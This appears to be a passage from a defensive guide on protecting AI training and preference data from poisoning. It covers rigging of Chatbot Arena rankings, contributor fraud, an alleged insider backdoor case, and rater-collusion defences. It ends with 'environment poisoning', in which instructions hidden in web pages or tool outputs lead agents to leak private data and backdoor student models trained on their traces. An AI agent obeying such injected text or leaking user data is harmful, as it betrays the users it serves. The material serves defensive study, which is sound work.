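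A collector can verify contributors' identities without holding their passports. An outside firm can check each document and give the collector a code that stays the same for each person. The collector can use this code to enforce a per-person limit or remove one person's work later, without learning the person's name. The firm still holds sensitive data, though, and some people won't trust it.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

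Researchers have measured how much fake or dishonest contributors can influence Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to rank them. Its operator, LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes by May 2025. The company's policy at the time offered developers early access to data for improving their models, so a rigged vote could become a dishonest preference label.

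High rankings bring publicity and customers, and people also bet on them. Struct, a site that tracks betting markets, lists a market for predicting which company would lead the ranking on September 30, 2025. It had 502 traders and a volume of $135,000.

The site hides the models' names so that voters can't favour one, but attackers can work them out. Huang and colleagues found that they could identify at least the family of most models by asking them who they were. The site discards votes when an answer contains a model's name, so they also tried a method that doesn't rely on names. They collected 50 answers from each model to the same prompt and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised a given model more than 95% of the time. A developer promoting its own model can identify it more easily, by logging the model's answers and looking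 for them on the site.

Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack on a record of 1.67 million real votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model up one place took 322 dishonest votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. A model in 129th place rose four places with only 381. Huang and colleagues say that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two such moves among the top five took 1,236 and 3,125.

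The attacker voted only when she recognised her model, and with 129 models and two in each comparison, it appeared only about

2/129 ≈ 1.6%

of the time. She therefore had to send about 18,000 prompts to cast the 322 votes, and 206,000 to cast the 3,127.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to exploit the other 98% of comparisons, in which the attacker's model does not appear. The site fits all the models' scores to all the votes at once, using the same function σ that turns a reward model's score gap into a probability, so a vote between two models can also change a third model's score. A vote against a close rival lowers the rival's score. A vote for a model that the attacker's model has often beaten makes those earlier wins count for more. With 20,000 votes, attackers raised their model by about 4 places on average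 if they acted only when it appeared, and by about 10 if they used every comparison. In one test, a model in 92nd place rose five or six places without appearing in any of the attacker's comparisons. Min and colleagues report that even a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank.

An attacker may be able to raise a model's ranking without casting a false vote. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added up to 10,000 votes to a set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. In one of their attacks, users write prompts in a language that the favoured model handles unusually well, then vote honestly. Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd to 18th place, and Croatian prompts raised another from 38th to 23rd. Some rankings moved after only 500 such prompts. Choosing prompts by type, such as mathematics or creative writing, worked about as well and would be harder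 to spot.

A search for dishonest votes can't detect this attack. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each language or subject equal weight in the ranking, however many votes it receives. Someone collecting preference data for training can go further and assign the prompts.

The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. This fits the pattern in the earlier poisoning experiments, because every honest vote affects the same few scores and so counteracts the attacker's votes. Large collections are safer in this respect, but a few votes can still change the top ranking when the leading scores are close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research from MIT and IBM in which removing 0.003% of the votes changed the leading model.

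All these attacks were simulations, and in January 2025 the site's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### What login, limits and detection add to the attacker's bill

Huang and colleagues write the total cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × A + N × B + C,

where N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number each account may take, A is the price of an account, B is the price of an action, and C is the cost of the classifier. The brackets mean rounding up. Every prompt counts as an action, including those after which she doesn't vote. On a site with no defences, one account is enough and actions are practically free, so only the classifier costs money. Collecting the models' answers costs about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the 200 prompts in the study.

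Take the 18,000 actions that moved the fifth-ranked model up one place. Suppose the site requires a login and allows 100 actions per account, and that accounts sell for a dollar each. (The dollar is an assumption.) The attacker needs 180 accounts, and her bill is

180 × $1 + $440 = $620.

With a limit of ten actions per account, she needs 1,800 accounts and pays $2,240. If the site also verifies identity documents, she has to pay 1,800 real people $50 each to take part, and her total cost rises to $90,440. Her cost depends on A/m, the price of an account divided by the number of actions it allows, so the limit and the identity check multiply each other's effect. A/m rises from one cent in the first case to five dollars in the last.

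Low limits need not bother honest users much. The 477,322 users in the data had cast an average of 3.5 votes each, although the data don't include how many prompts they sent without voting. A daily limit is weaker than a limit on the total, because an attacker with one account and 100 actions a day can still finish in 180 days. The leaderboard will have changed by then, but someone poisoning a dataset that takes a year to collect has time to wait.

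In May 2025, LMArena limited the number of votes per internet address per day and ran an automatic bot check on every chat and vote. It planned to add optional login but had not yet done so. An internet address does not reliably identify one person, since a whole student residence may share one and an attacker can rent thousands. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer lists the safeguards on votes.

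Huang and colleagues also propose ignoring or discounting votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then need a new classifier for each prompt, which comes to

18,000 × $2.20 = $39,600.

This estimate is probably too high. Min and colleagues took a few hours to train a classifier that told 25 models apart with about 79% accuracy on prompts that weren't in its training data, so their attacker wouldn't have to pay for a new classifier each time.

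Voting patterns can also reveal an attacker. Huang and colleagues calculated how likely an account's votes would be if an ordinary user had cast them. They flagged the account if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users had votes that unlikely. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their own model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking then. The site could publish a slightly falsified ranking to expose anyone who copied it, but larger changes would mislead other users more.

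Min and colleagues defeated a detector of this kind by mixing in about 20% ordinary votes. The detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tried discarding individual votes against a strong favourite. At the strictest setting they tested, the best attacks still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten. In training data, such a filter would also delete honest dissenting votes.

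None of these measures stops an attacker who can hire many real people, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Fleisig and colleagues make a more modest case for verified logins, which would force an attacker to coordinate many voters and so increase the chance that one of them reveals the scheme.

### Screening people who work for pay

A paid contributor earns money while poisoning the data, whereas someone who rigs a public vote has to pay for accounts. Paid work also attracts people who have no interest in the model and want the money for as little effort as possible.

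Scale AI, which hires freelancers to produce training data, was supposed to staff a programme for Google called Bulba Experts with experts in relevant fields. Instead, contributors flooded it with what internal documents describe as spam, including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. The documents cover March 2023 to April 2024 and were reported in an *Inc.* article, which Futurism summarises. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor from the same article as saying, "They had no authentication at the beginning." It also quotes Scale's spokesperson, who said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers.

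Even if every allegation is true, this was fraud for pay, not data poisoning. Nobody has suggested that these contributors wanted to make Google's models behave in a particular way, and the published accounts don't establish that the spam reached Google. But a programme that admits people who submit gibberish will also admit an attacker, whose work will look much better.

Scale also protected its instructions to contributors poorly. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that the company left training materials for three clients in online documents that anyone could open, some of them editable. A stranger who changed such a document could mislead every honest contributor who followed it, and limits on contributors would not apply to her.

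An identity check establishes who submitted a text but doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote it. Chatbot text can also undermine a limit on how much each person contributes. If 50 people each paste in 20 answers from the same chatbot, the dataset contains 1,000 examples with that chatbot's habits and errors. The text may also pass on hidden traits to a model trained on it, as in the number-list experiments described earlier.

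The classifiers that identify models on Chatbot Arena might help collectors detect chatbot-written submissions. A collector also knows the exact prompt, and can give it to popular chatbots and compare their answers with the contributor's. But these studies tested text that came straight from a model, not text that a person had edited to hide its origin. The collector should say in advance what help is allowed, because these checks may also flag someone who uses a chatbot to correct her grammar.

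Paying per item makes cheating attractive. Suppose a careful answer takes 15 minutes and pays $5, or $20 an hour. Pasting in a chatbot's answer takes one minute, or $300 an hour. If the collector checks one answer in ten and only refuses to pay for the bad ones, a cheat still makes $270 an hour. The incentive to cheat disappears if the collector holds back a week's pay until the checks are done and cancels all of it if they reveal fraud. That penalty is harsh enough to require a human decision and a right of appeal. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives people a reason to work slowly.

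None of these pay schemes deters an attacker, who may be willing to work carefully for the standard rate. Qualification tests don't stop her either, because they measure skill, not intentions. They also don't ensure that the person who passed does the later work, since that person can sell the account. Repeating the identity check at random times makes a sold account less useful.

Probation is more effective against Sybil attacks. New contributors start with work that the collector reviews in full, and they get larger quotas and sensitive subjects only after months of good results. If each account needs 20 hours of acceptable work before it can influence the model, an attacker with ten accounts has to put in 200 hours. The collector pays her for those hours, so she loses only time. An attacker can also earn a good record, so promotion should never remove the limit on what one person can add.

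Device and location checks flag accounts that share a computer, an internet address or payment details, or that are used from a country other than their owner's. These signs can have innocent causes. Relatives may share a laptop, and people under repressive governments often hide their location for safety. Collectors should therefore ask questions about a match before banning anyone. The checks also create a sensitive record of people's movements and equipment, so collectors should store it apart from the contributions and delete the raw data once they have resolved any matches.

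### What an insider could reach at ByteDance

Vetting an employee makes an attack less likely but can make a successful one much worse. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of its AI models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). According to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, the company confirmed that he had disrupted one of his own team's training tasks but denied any effect on the project or its business. Online, he was rumoured to have acted out of anger over how the team shared its resources and to have caused losses of tens of millions of dollars, a figure ByteDance called exaggerated.

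The company later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, the South China Morning Post reports. According to People Matters, ByteDance alleges that he interrupted and reversed training runs, altered colleagues' model weights, and hid a backdoor in saved copies of models. Here, "backdoor" means program code that gives someone unauthorised access, not a behaviour that a model learns from data. He also allegedly attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the cause of the problems, and used what he heard to refine his methods. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation.

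The alleged conduct was sabotage of code and models, not data poisoning, but the alleged access would be at least as dangerous for data. An intern could apparently change other people's files and stop jobs he had not started. Someone with the same rights over a preference database could flip labels already in it, which no limit on submissions would prevent. Staff who manage contributors' work should therefore have read-only access to it. People who might have caused a fault should also stay out of the investigation.

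### Setting a limit for one person

The most that one verified person can add should be well below the smallest amount known to do damage. A simple way to calculate the limit is

limit = D / (k × s),

where D is that damaging amount, k is the number of identities the collector thinks one attacker might control, and s is a safety margin in case the next attack is more efficient than the published ones.

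About 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining. With k = 5 and s = 2, each person may add

250 / (5 × 2) = 25 documents.

The equivalent for preference data starts from the 212 poisoned comparisons that reversed a reward model's judgement on prompts containing a trigger:

212 / (5 × 2) ≈ 21 comparisons.

At two minutes per comparison, that is 42 minutes of work. A dataset of 42,500 comparisons, the size used in that experiment, would need more than 2,000 raters. If the collector verifies identities well enough to make k = 1 realistic, the limit rises to 106 comparisons and about 400 raters are enough. The savings on recruitment may well pay for the identity checks.

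Without such checks, the limit does little to stop an attacker. Submitting 250 documents at 25 per account takes ten accounts, which would cost $10 at a dollar each.

Neither starting figure is a proven threshold. The 212 comparisons were the smallest number the researchers tested, so fewer might also work, although changing the finished chatbot took about ten times as many. In one experiment, 20 demonstrations were enough. The same formula would then allow two demonstrations per person, a limit no commissioned project could afford.

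When the strict limit is too expensive, the collector can apply it only to contributions that nobody else has checked, and let people do more work if others review or repeat it. Limits by subject also help. For example, a rater might be allowed to judge 1,000 comparisons in total but no more than 21 on vaccines. Subject limits work only if the collector assigns the questions, because a rater who writes her own can put the same trigger into prompts on 50 different subjects.

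The limit has to apply to each person's total contributions across all accounts and projects. Someone who works for two suppliers can reach the limit at each, and a buyer who merges the suppliers' data won't notice if the files have no contributor codes. Buyers should ask for those codes in the contract and have the suppliers use the same verification firm, so that each person has the same code at every supplier.

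## Designing tasks so that no single contributor decides an example

Limiting how much each person contributes doesn't protect the examples she does contribute. If she writes a question and also judges the answers to it, she controls the whole example. Anthropic collected its 2022 preference data this way, including the comparisons that Rando and Tramèr later poisoned. In the task that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a worker typed a message to a chatbot, saw two replies and chose the more helpful one, or the more harmful one if her job was to provoke bad behaviour. The conversation then continued from the reply she chose.

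About 20 workers produced around 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of 4% each. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison about 5% of the comparisons to corrupt a finished chatbot, so two average workers from this group, or perhaps the busiest one alone, could have supplied enough. Anthropic evaluated these workers mainly by reading their conversations, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and did not filter them by how often they agreed with others. Reading conversations is a sensible way to find careless workers, but it can miss an attacker who writes well.

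### Separating the writer from the rater

The simplest improvement is to have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote. To see how much this could help, suppose colluding contributors write 5% of the prompts in a dataset of 42,530 comparisons and do 5% of the rating. They put a trigger in every prompt they write and pick the harmful answer whenever they see the trigger. Assume also that honest raters never make mistakes.

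| Who judges the answers | Triggered prompts with a dishonest label | Poisoned comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompt | 100% | 2,127 |
| One other person, assigned at random | 5% | 106 |
| The majority of three people, assigned at random | 0.725% | 15 |

The last percentage is the chance that at least two of the three raters belong to the group. With ε for the group's share of the rating, it is

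3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³,

where the first part covers exactly two colluders and the second covers three.

The protection is better than these counts suggest, because with one separate rater, about 2,020 of the triggered prompts stay in the dataset with honest labels. Honest labels on triggered prompts then outnumber dishonest ones by 19 to 1, which was not the case in the original experiment. By the balance formula for reward models, log((1 − ε)/ε), the safe answer is 2.9 points ahead.

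Using a separate rater adds no ratings, although she has to read a conversation she didn't write. Using three raters adds 85,060 ratings, or about 2,800 hours at two minutes each. A collector who doesn't have that much rater time could reserve the three-person vote for sensitive subjects.

Having one person write and another judge is harder when each choice determines how the conversation continues, as it did in Anthropic's task. The writer could still pick which reply to continue from, but only the other person's judgement would go into the training set.

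The figures in the table depend on random assignment. If raters choose tasks from a list, colluders can look for prompts that contain their trigger and take all of them. The figures are also correct only if 5% is the group's true share of the work, which the collector can't know without checking identities.

### How honest mistakes help colluders

Real raters make mistakes. If two people each err on a quarter of all comparisons, independently of one another, they agree

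0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of the time. This is close to the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and its workers on about 320 comparisons. Other projects have done better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time in one group and 77.3% in another. By the same calculation, those figures correspond to error rates of about 16% and 13%. The conversion is rough, because people may disagree without either being wrong.

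An error rate of 25% changes the result for the triggered prompts considerably:

| Who judges the answers | Wrong labels, no colluders | Wrong labels, 5% colluders | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 25.0% | 28.8% | 3.8 points |
| The majority of three | 15.6% | 20.0% | 4.4 points |

The majority vote still reduces the total number of errors, but it no longer reduces the harm that colluders add. Colluders now cause about 94 extra wrong labels, compared with 15 when honest raters were perfect. Two honest raters disagree 37.5% of the time, and whenever they do, a colluder who is the third rater decides the result. Clearer instructions therefore protect against attackers as well as careless work.

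Even so, 426 wrong labels on triggered prompts are far less harmful than 2,127. Most of the 426 are honest mistakes, and honest raters make the same mistakes on prompts without the trigger, so the reward model learns nothing about the trigger from them. With a three-person vote, the balance formula puts the safe answer about 1.7 points ahead on ordinary prompts, and the trigger only lowers that lead to about 1.4 points.

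A majority vote doesn't help when honest raters share a mistake. Bai and colleagues report that their workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, presumably because few of them clicked the links. The collector has to correct this kind of error by changing the task, for example by removing or checking links before anyone rates the reply.

### What raters should know about one another

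In blind review, a rater doesn't know who wrote the prompt, which model wrote each answer or how other people voted. Honest raters then can't copy one another, and a colluder can't see which examples her vote would decide. However, colluders can still recognize a trigger they agreed on and talk to each other elsewhere.

Forbidding raters from talking to each other at all would probably do more harm than good. Anthropic invited its selected workers to a shared chat channel, where they could report problems. When workers pointed out that one kind of model was slow to reply, the company raised the pay for using it. Crowdworkers also have their own forums, which a collector can't close.

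### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer that the collector mixes in with the others to check a contributor's work. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) lists what a good set of gold questions needs. Each question must have one clear answer and look like the ordinary ones. The correct answers should be spread evenly over the options, and no worker should see the same question often. The set also has to be small, because experts usually write the answers and the collector pays workers for responses that add nothing new to the dataset, but keeping it small conflicts with most of the other requirements.

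*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a common rule of thumb from earlier research: the number of gold questions, whose answers are already known, should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who rates 400 comparisons would then answer 20 gold questions. Shorter tests are easier to pass by guessing. The platform that Checco and colleagues studied required workers, by default, to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% of them right. A person clicking at random between two options would pass a four-question test 31% of the time, but would pass a 19-question test with the same threshold only 3% of the time.

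Gold questions are harder to write for preference data, because many comparisons have no correct answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes selecting comparisons whose answer is highly certain. This is fair to honest raters, but a malicious rater can easily pass by answering the obvious questions correctly and lying only about close calls, which in Wu's experiment were the most damaging comparisons to flip.

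A rater who lies only about vaccines will pass any test on other subjects. If 1% of gold questions concern vaccines, a set of 20 has an 18% chance of including one. Collectors should therefore write extra gold questions on the subjects where a false answer would do the most harm.

### How workers can learn to recognise gold questions

Gold questions repeat more often than ordinary ones because the set is small. Perhaps three people answer each ordinary question, while dozens may see the same gold question. Workers who pool records of the questions they have seen can recognise the ones that recur and answer only those carefully.

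Checco and colleagues simulated this with the logs of two real jobs in which workers classified political sentences, assuming that every worker took part in the scheme. In the first job, which had 336 workers, the scheme cut working time to about a fifth once enough records had accumulated, if gold questions were scarce or few people answered each ordinary question. In the second, which had 230 workers, it saved about half the time. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the required 70% in both jobs. But the scheme needs wide participation, since colluders saved almost no time when they made up only a tenth of the workers.

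Real workers behaved better than the simulation assumed. The researchers ran an experiment with 244 people, some of whom saw labels marking the likely gold questions. When the labels were reliable, people spent more time on the marked questions but were no less accurate on the others. These were ordinary paid workers, however, and an attacker who can recognise gold questions can answer them honestly and lie on the rest.

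A larger set of gold questions is the obvious countermeasure, but it is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the first job. Always showing the gold question that workers had seen least made no significant difference. New gold questions generated by a program would work better if they differed enough from one another. For preference data, a collector could take a good answer, insert a plain factual error into a copy, and check that the rater prefers the original.

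Another option is to retire each gold question once it has appeared as often as an ordinary one. If three people rate each ordinary comparison, a gold question retired after three uses doesn't stand out by its frequency. But testing 1,000 raters on ten gold questions each would then require about 3,300 different questions.

Checco and colleagues also suggest keeping workers for longer. Fewer newcomers then have to take the initial test, so each gold question appears less often. This conflicts with strict limits on how much one person may contribute. A project that spreads its work over thousands of workers to limit each one's influence needs many more gold questions than one that relies on a few dozen workers.

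### Hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is a question that the same person answers twice, some time apart, without being told it is a repeat. It needs no correct answer, so it also works for matters of taste. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100.

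Asking a contributor the same question more than once reveals people who click at random and questions too vague to answer. It is nearly useless against an attacker, because someone who follows a rule such as "always prefer the answer that doubts vaccines" will give the same answer each time, while an honest person who is still making up her mind may not.

### Weighing raters by their estimated reliability

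When several people answer each question, a collector can estimate how reliable each of them is without any gold questions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for medical records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true answer. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and then alternates between two calculations:

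- From the current answers, estimate each person's error pattern, meaning how often she gives each response when the true answer is "safe" and how often when it is "unsafe".
- From the error patterns, recalculate how probable each answer is for every question, giving more weight to reliable people.

The calculation stops when the error patterns hardly change between rounds, or after a fixed number of rounds (*SkillAggregation*, 2024). *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) presents a faster version of this alternating calculation.

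An example shows how this can overrule a majority. Ann and Ben answer ten questions and agree on all of them. Cleo, Dan and Eve each disagree with them on four questions. All three happen to make the same mistake on question 10, and each is the only one to disagree on three other questions. For simplicity, each person gets a single accuracy figure.

The majority sides with Ann and Ben on the first nine questions and against them on question 10. Measured against these provisional answers, Ann and Ben are right 90% of the time and the other three 70%. For question 10, the calculation compares how likely the five votes would be under each answer. If Ann and Ben are right, the probability is

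0.9² × 0.3³ = 0.0219,

and if the other three are right, it is

0.1² × 0.7³ = 0.0034.

Ann and Ben's answer is therefore about 6.4 times as likely as the alternative, or 86% probable, so the answer to question 10 changes to theirs. In the next round, Ann and Ben score close to 100% and the others about 60%, which makes the new answer more certain.

The method fails if Cleo, Dan and Eve are working together. Suppose they answer the first nine questions correctly and give the same false answer to question 10. Their answer again wins the majority vote, so they score ten out of ten, while Ann and Ben, who answered honestly, score nine. Recalculating then makes the false answer look more certain. No one can tell from the votes that the majority is lying, because the votes would be the same if Ann and Ben had both made a mistake.

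Weighting can even help an attacker who is outnumbered. Suppose she works honestly until her estimated accuracy is 99%, then lies about a question that two honest raters with an accuracy of 80% also answer. The odds in favour of her answer are

(0.99/0.01) : (0.8/0.2)² = 99 : 16,

so the calculation gives her lie a probability of 86%. An ordinary majority vote would have rejected it. A collector who uses such weights should cap them, so that no one can outvote two other people.

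*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) tested attacks on methods that combine workers' numerical estimates. Errors rose substantially when 10% of the workers were malicious. The paper proposes two defences, both of which reduced the errors substantially. One takes the median of several weighted averages, and the other removes workers whose answers have a suspicious influence on the result.

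When a majority of raters collude, the collector needs information from outside the pool of raters. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves that a few of the collector's own judgements can be enough to pick out a set of items nearly as good as the best ones. This holds even if most raters are unreliable and coordinate with full knowledge of what the honest ones do, as long as some minimum share is honest. In the example, the collector would only have to answer question 10 herself to see which group to trust.

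### Judging people by their record over many messages

Public chatbots seldom have three people judge the same message, but they may have many messages from the same person. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether those messages help separate helpful users from trolls. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using about 200 labeled messages from users who each supplied around ten. In the main test, half of the simulated users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

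All the filters begin in the same way. The researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one of them, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. One filter removes each label that the model disagrees with. Another removes everything from a user whose labels disagree too often, and a third combines both rules. A fourth gives each message a blended score,

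α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other messages),

and removes messages that score below a threshold. Trust in a message is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label. With α = 0.5, a doubtful message rated 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but only 0.45 if they average 0.3.

The table shows the classifier's error rates after each kind of filtering. The last column is for trolls who submitted only unsafe messages, worded to make the danger hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe.

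| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who give wrong labels | Trolls who pass off unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| By user and message | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Blended score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter came closest to perfect removal. Removing whole users worked less well on its own because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. But against the trolls in the last column, all four filters made the classifier worse than using no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult kind. If so, a collector could help by commissioning such messages.

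The researchers also tried the blended score on real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers had judged each of 527 messages, and the score identified the bad ones better than a filter that looked at each message alone. This supports using a person's record, but only to detect people who misbehave often, because an attacker who lies about one comparison in 20 would have a better record than most of Anthropic's honest workers.

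### What happens to honest minorities

Filtering always removes some good data. In the main test, the benchmark counted only 54% of the examples that Ju and colleagues' combined filter removed as troll examples. There is evidence that this loss affects some opinions more than others, which makes it matter more.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They measured how differently each person scored pairs of similar prompts, then removed the most inconsistent raters. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. The more inconsistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average, so removing such people made the remaining data stricter. The raters' age, politics and other recorded traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

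Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that many ratings don't express stable preferences. One person, for example, scored two versions of a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Their interpretation is plausible for such cases, but the way people use the scale may explain part of the pattern. Someone who scores everything above 90 can't give two versions scores more than ten points apart, as someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Four of the seven pairs also differed in meaning, so some differences in score were justified. The filter may therefore have removed people who make finer distinctions along with people who answer carelessly. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

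Filters based on agreement with the majority are even riskier, because they treat every minority opinion as an error. Paying people for agreement has a similar effect. *AVeCQ* (2023), a paper on anonymous crowdsourcing, warns that workers may then report what they expect others to answer instead of what they think. It mentions fixed pay as a common remedy.

Collectors can reduce the damage by judging reliability only on questions with a checkable answer, and by keeping every vote, not just the winning one. If a third of the raters disagree, a reward model trained on individual votes learns that split. Keeping every vote can still protect against triggers. If three randomly assigned people rate each triggered prompt and 5% of the raters collude, honest raters cast about 95% of the votes on those prompts. Collectors should also have a person review the work of anyone whose answers consistently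 differ from other raters' on one subject before removing it.

### Raters who exaggerate to get their way

Some raters misreport their real preferences to gain more influence over the model. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, explain why this can work. Training a reward model on comparisons amounts to holding an election, usually one that resembles the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns a point for every option the voter ranks below it.

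Suppose answers A, B and C have 9, 10 and 2 points before the last rater votes. She likes A best, then B, then C. An honest ranking adds two points to A and one to B, leaving them tied at 11. If she falsely ranks B last, A wins by 11 to 10. In a comparison task, she would do this by choosing C over B.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting her preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by reporting a strong preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including her, cares about.

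Making a method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce its benefit to the raters as a group. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same restriction applies to training on preferences, so with k raters, the worst-case benefit to the group is at most 1/k of what an ideal method could achieve, or 5% for 20 raters.

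One proposed compromise removes most of raters' incentive to lie. It separately estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then takes the median value for each feature across raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five raters value bluntness at −2, 0, 1, 2 and 4. Both the average and the median are 1. If the last rater reports 40 instead, the average jumps to 8.2 but the median stays at 1. The median also limits the influence of colluders. If 20 of 400 raters report extreme values, they move the median past only about ten of the honest raters. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels, so this protection too comes partly from reducing dissenters' influence.

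The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, the guarantee limits the loss in quality to about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons per rater. More raters reduce the first part but increase the second, and doubling k requires four times as many comparisons from each person to compensate. With 2,000 raters limited to 21 comparisons each, and only ten features, the second part is about 1,400, far too large to guarantee anything.

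The median therefore suits a small panel whose members each judge thousands of comparisons, while strict per-person limits require a large crowd. A collector could try to combine the two methods by randomly dividing a crowd into groups, estimating a set of values for each group and taking the median across groups. One person with one account could then distort only her own group's values, but colluders spread across all the groups could still shift every group's values slightly.

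## Securing the environment in which demonstrations are recorded

Random assignment and repeated judgements limit what one contributor can do to a dataset, but a recorded demonstration also contains material that no contributor supplied. When a person or software agent books a flight, for example, the recording includes every page the site displayed. Anyone who controls one of those pages, or a tool the agent uses, can influence the training data without having an account, signing a contract or passing an identity check.

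### How a web page gets into the training data

A recording, usually called a trace, pairs what the agent observed at each step, such as a page's text or a tool's output, with what it did next. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong model, the teacher, carry out the tasks and then train a smaller student model on its traces.

A teacher model reads everything in a page's code, including text that a person looking at the screen can't see. An attacker can use that text to give the teacher instructions, which is known as prompt injection. If the teacher follows them, the harm normally ends with that task, but if the trace enters a training set, the student learns to do the same thing. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this environment poisoning.

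### Three points of attack

Boisvert and colleagues compared environment poisoning with two attacks from earlier research. In direct poisoning, the attacker poses as a data supplier and provides altered traces. In the second, the attacker publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it. In the main experiments, the backdoor was meant to make the agent send private information to the attacker's server.

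The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer service by calling tools, for example to look up an order. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on websites through a browser.

Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold. Among about 4,000 customer-service traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect and 80 made the agent leak data in 1% of tasks, but 100 raised the rate to 97%. In web tasks, with about 45,000 clean examples, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225, and 454 made the attack succeed 99% of the time. With 200 poisoned customer-service traces, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model also leaked data in 82% of airline tasks, although the poisoned traces all concerned retail.

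The attacker poisoned the environment without touching the dataset. In the customer-service setting, she controlled one tool and added an instruction to its output, which contaminated 200 of about 4,000 traces. On the web, she hid an instruction in some pages, which contaminated 1,242 of about 54,000 traces. These web traces had also passed two automatic checks, in which one language model inferred each trace's apparent goal and another scored whether the actions made sense for that goal.

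The table shows how the student models performed when they encountered the injected text again. LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian are guardrail programs that inspect what an agent reads and does, and stop the task if they detect something harmful.

| Condition | Customer service: tasks completed | Customer service: attacks succeeded | Web: tasks completed | Web: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
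| Before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 17% | 0.6% | 41% |
| After fine-tuning on the poisoned dataset | 43.8% | 100% | 16.3% | 91.7% |
| The same, with LlamaFirewall | 43.2% | 100% | 15.2% | 84.6% |
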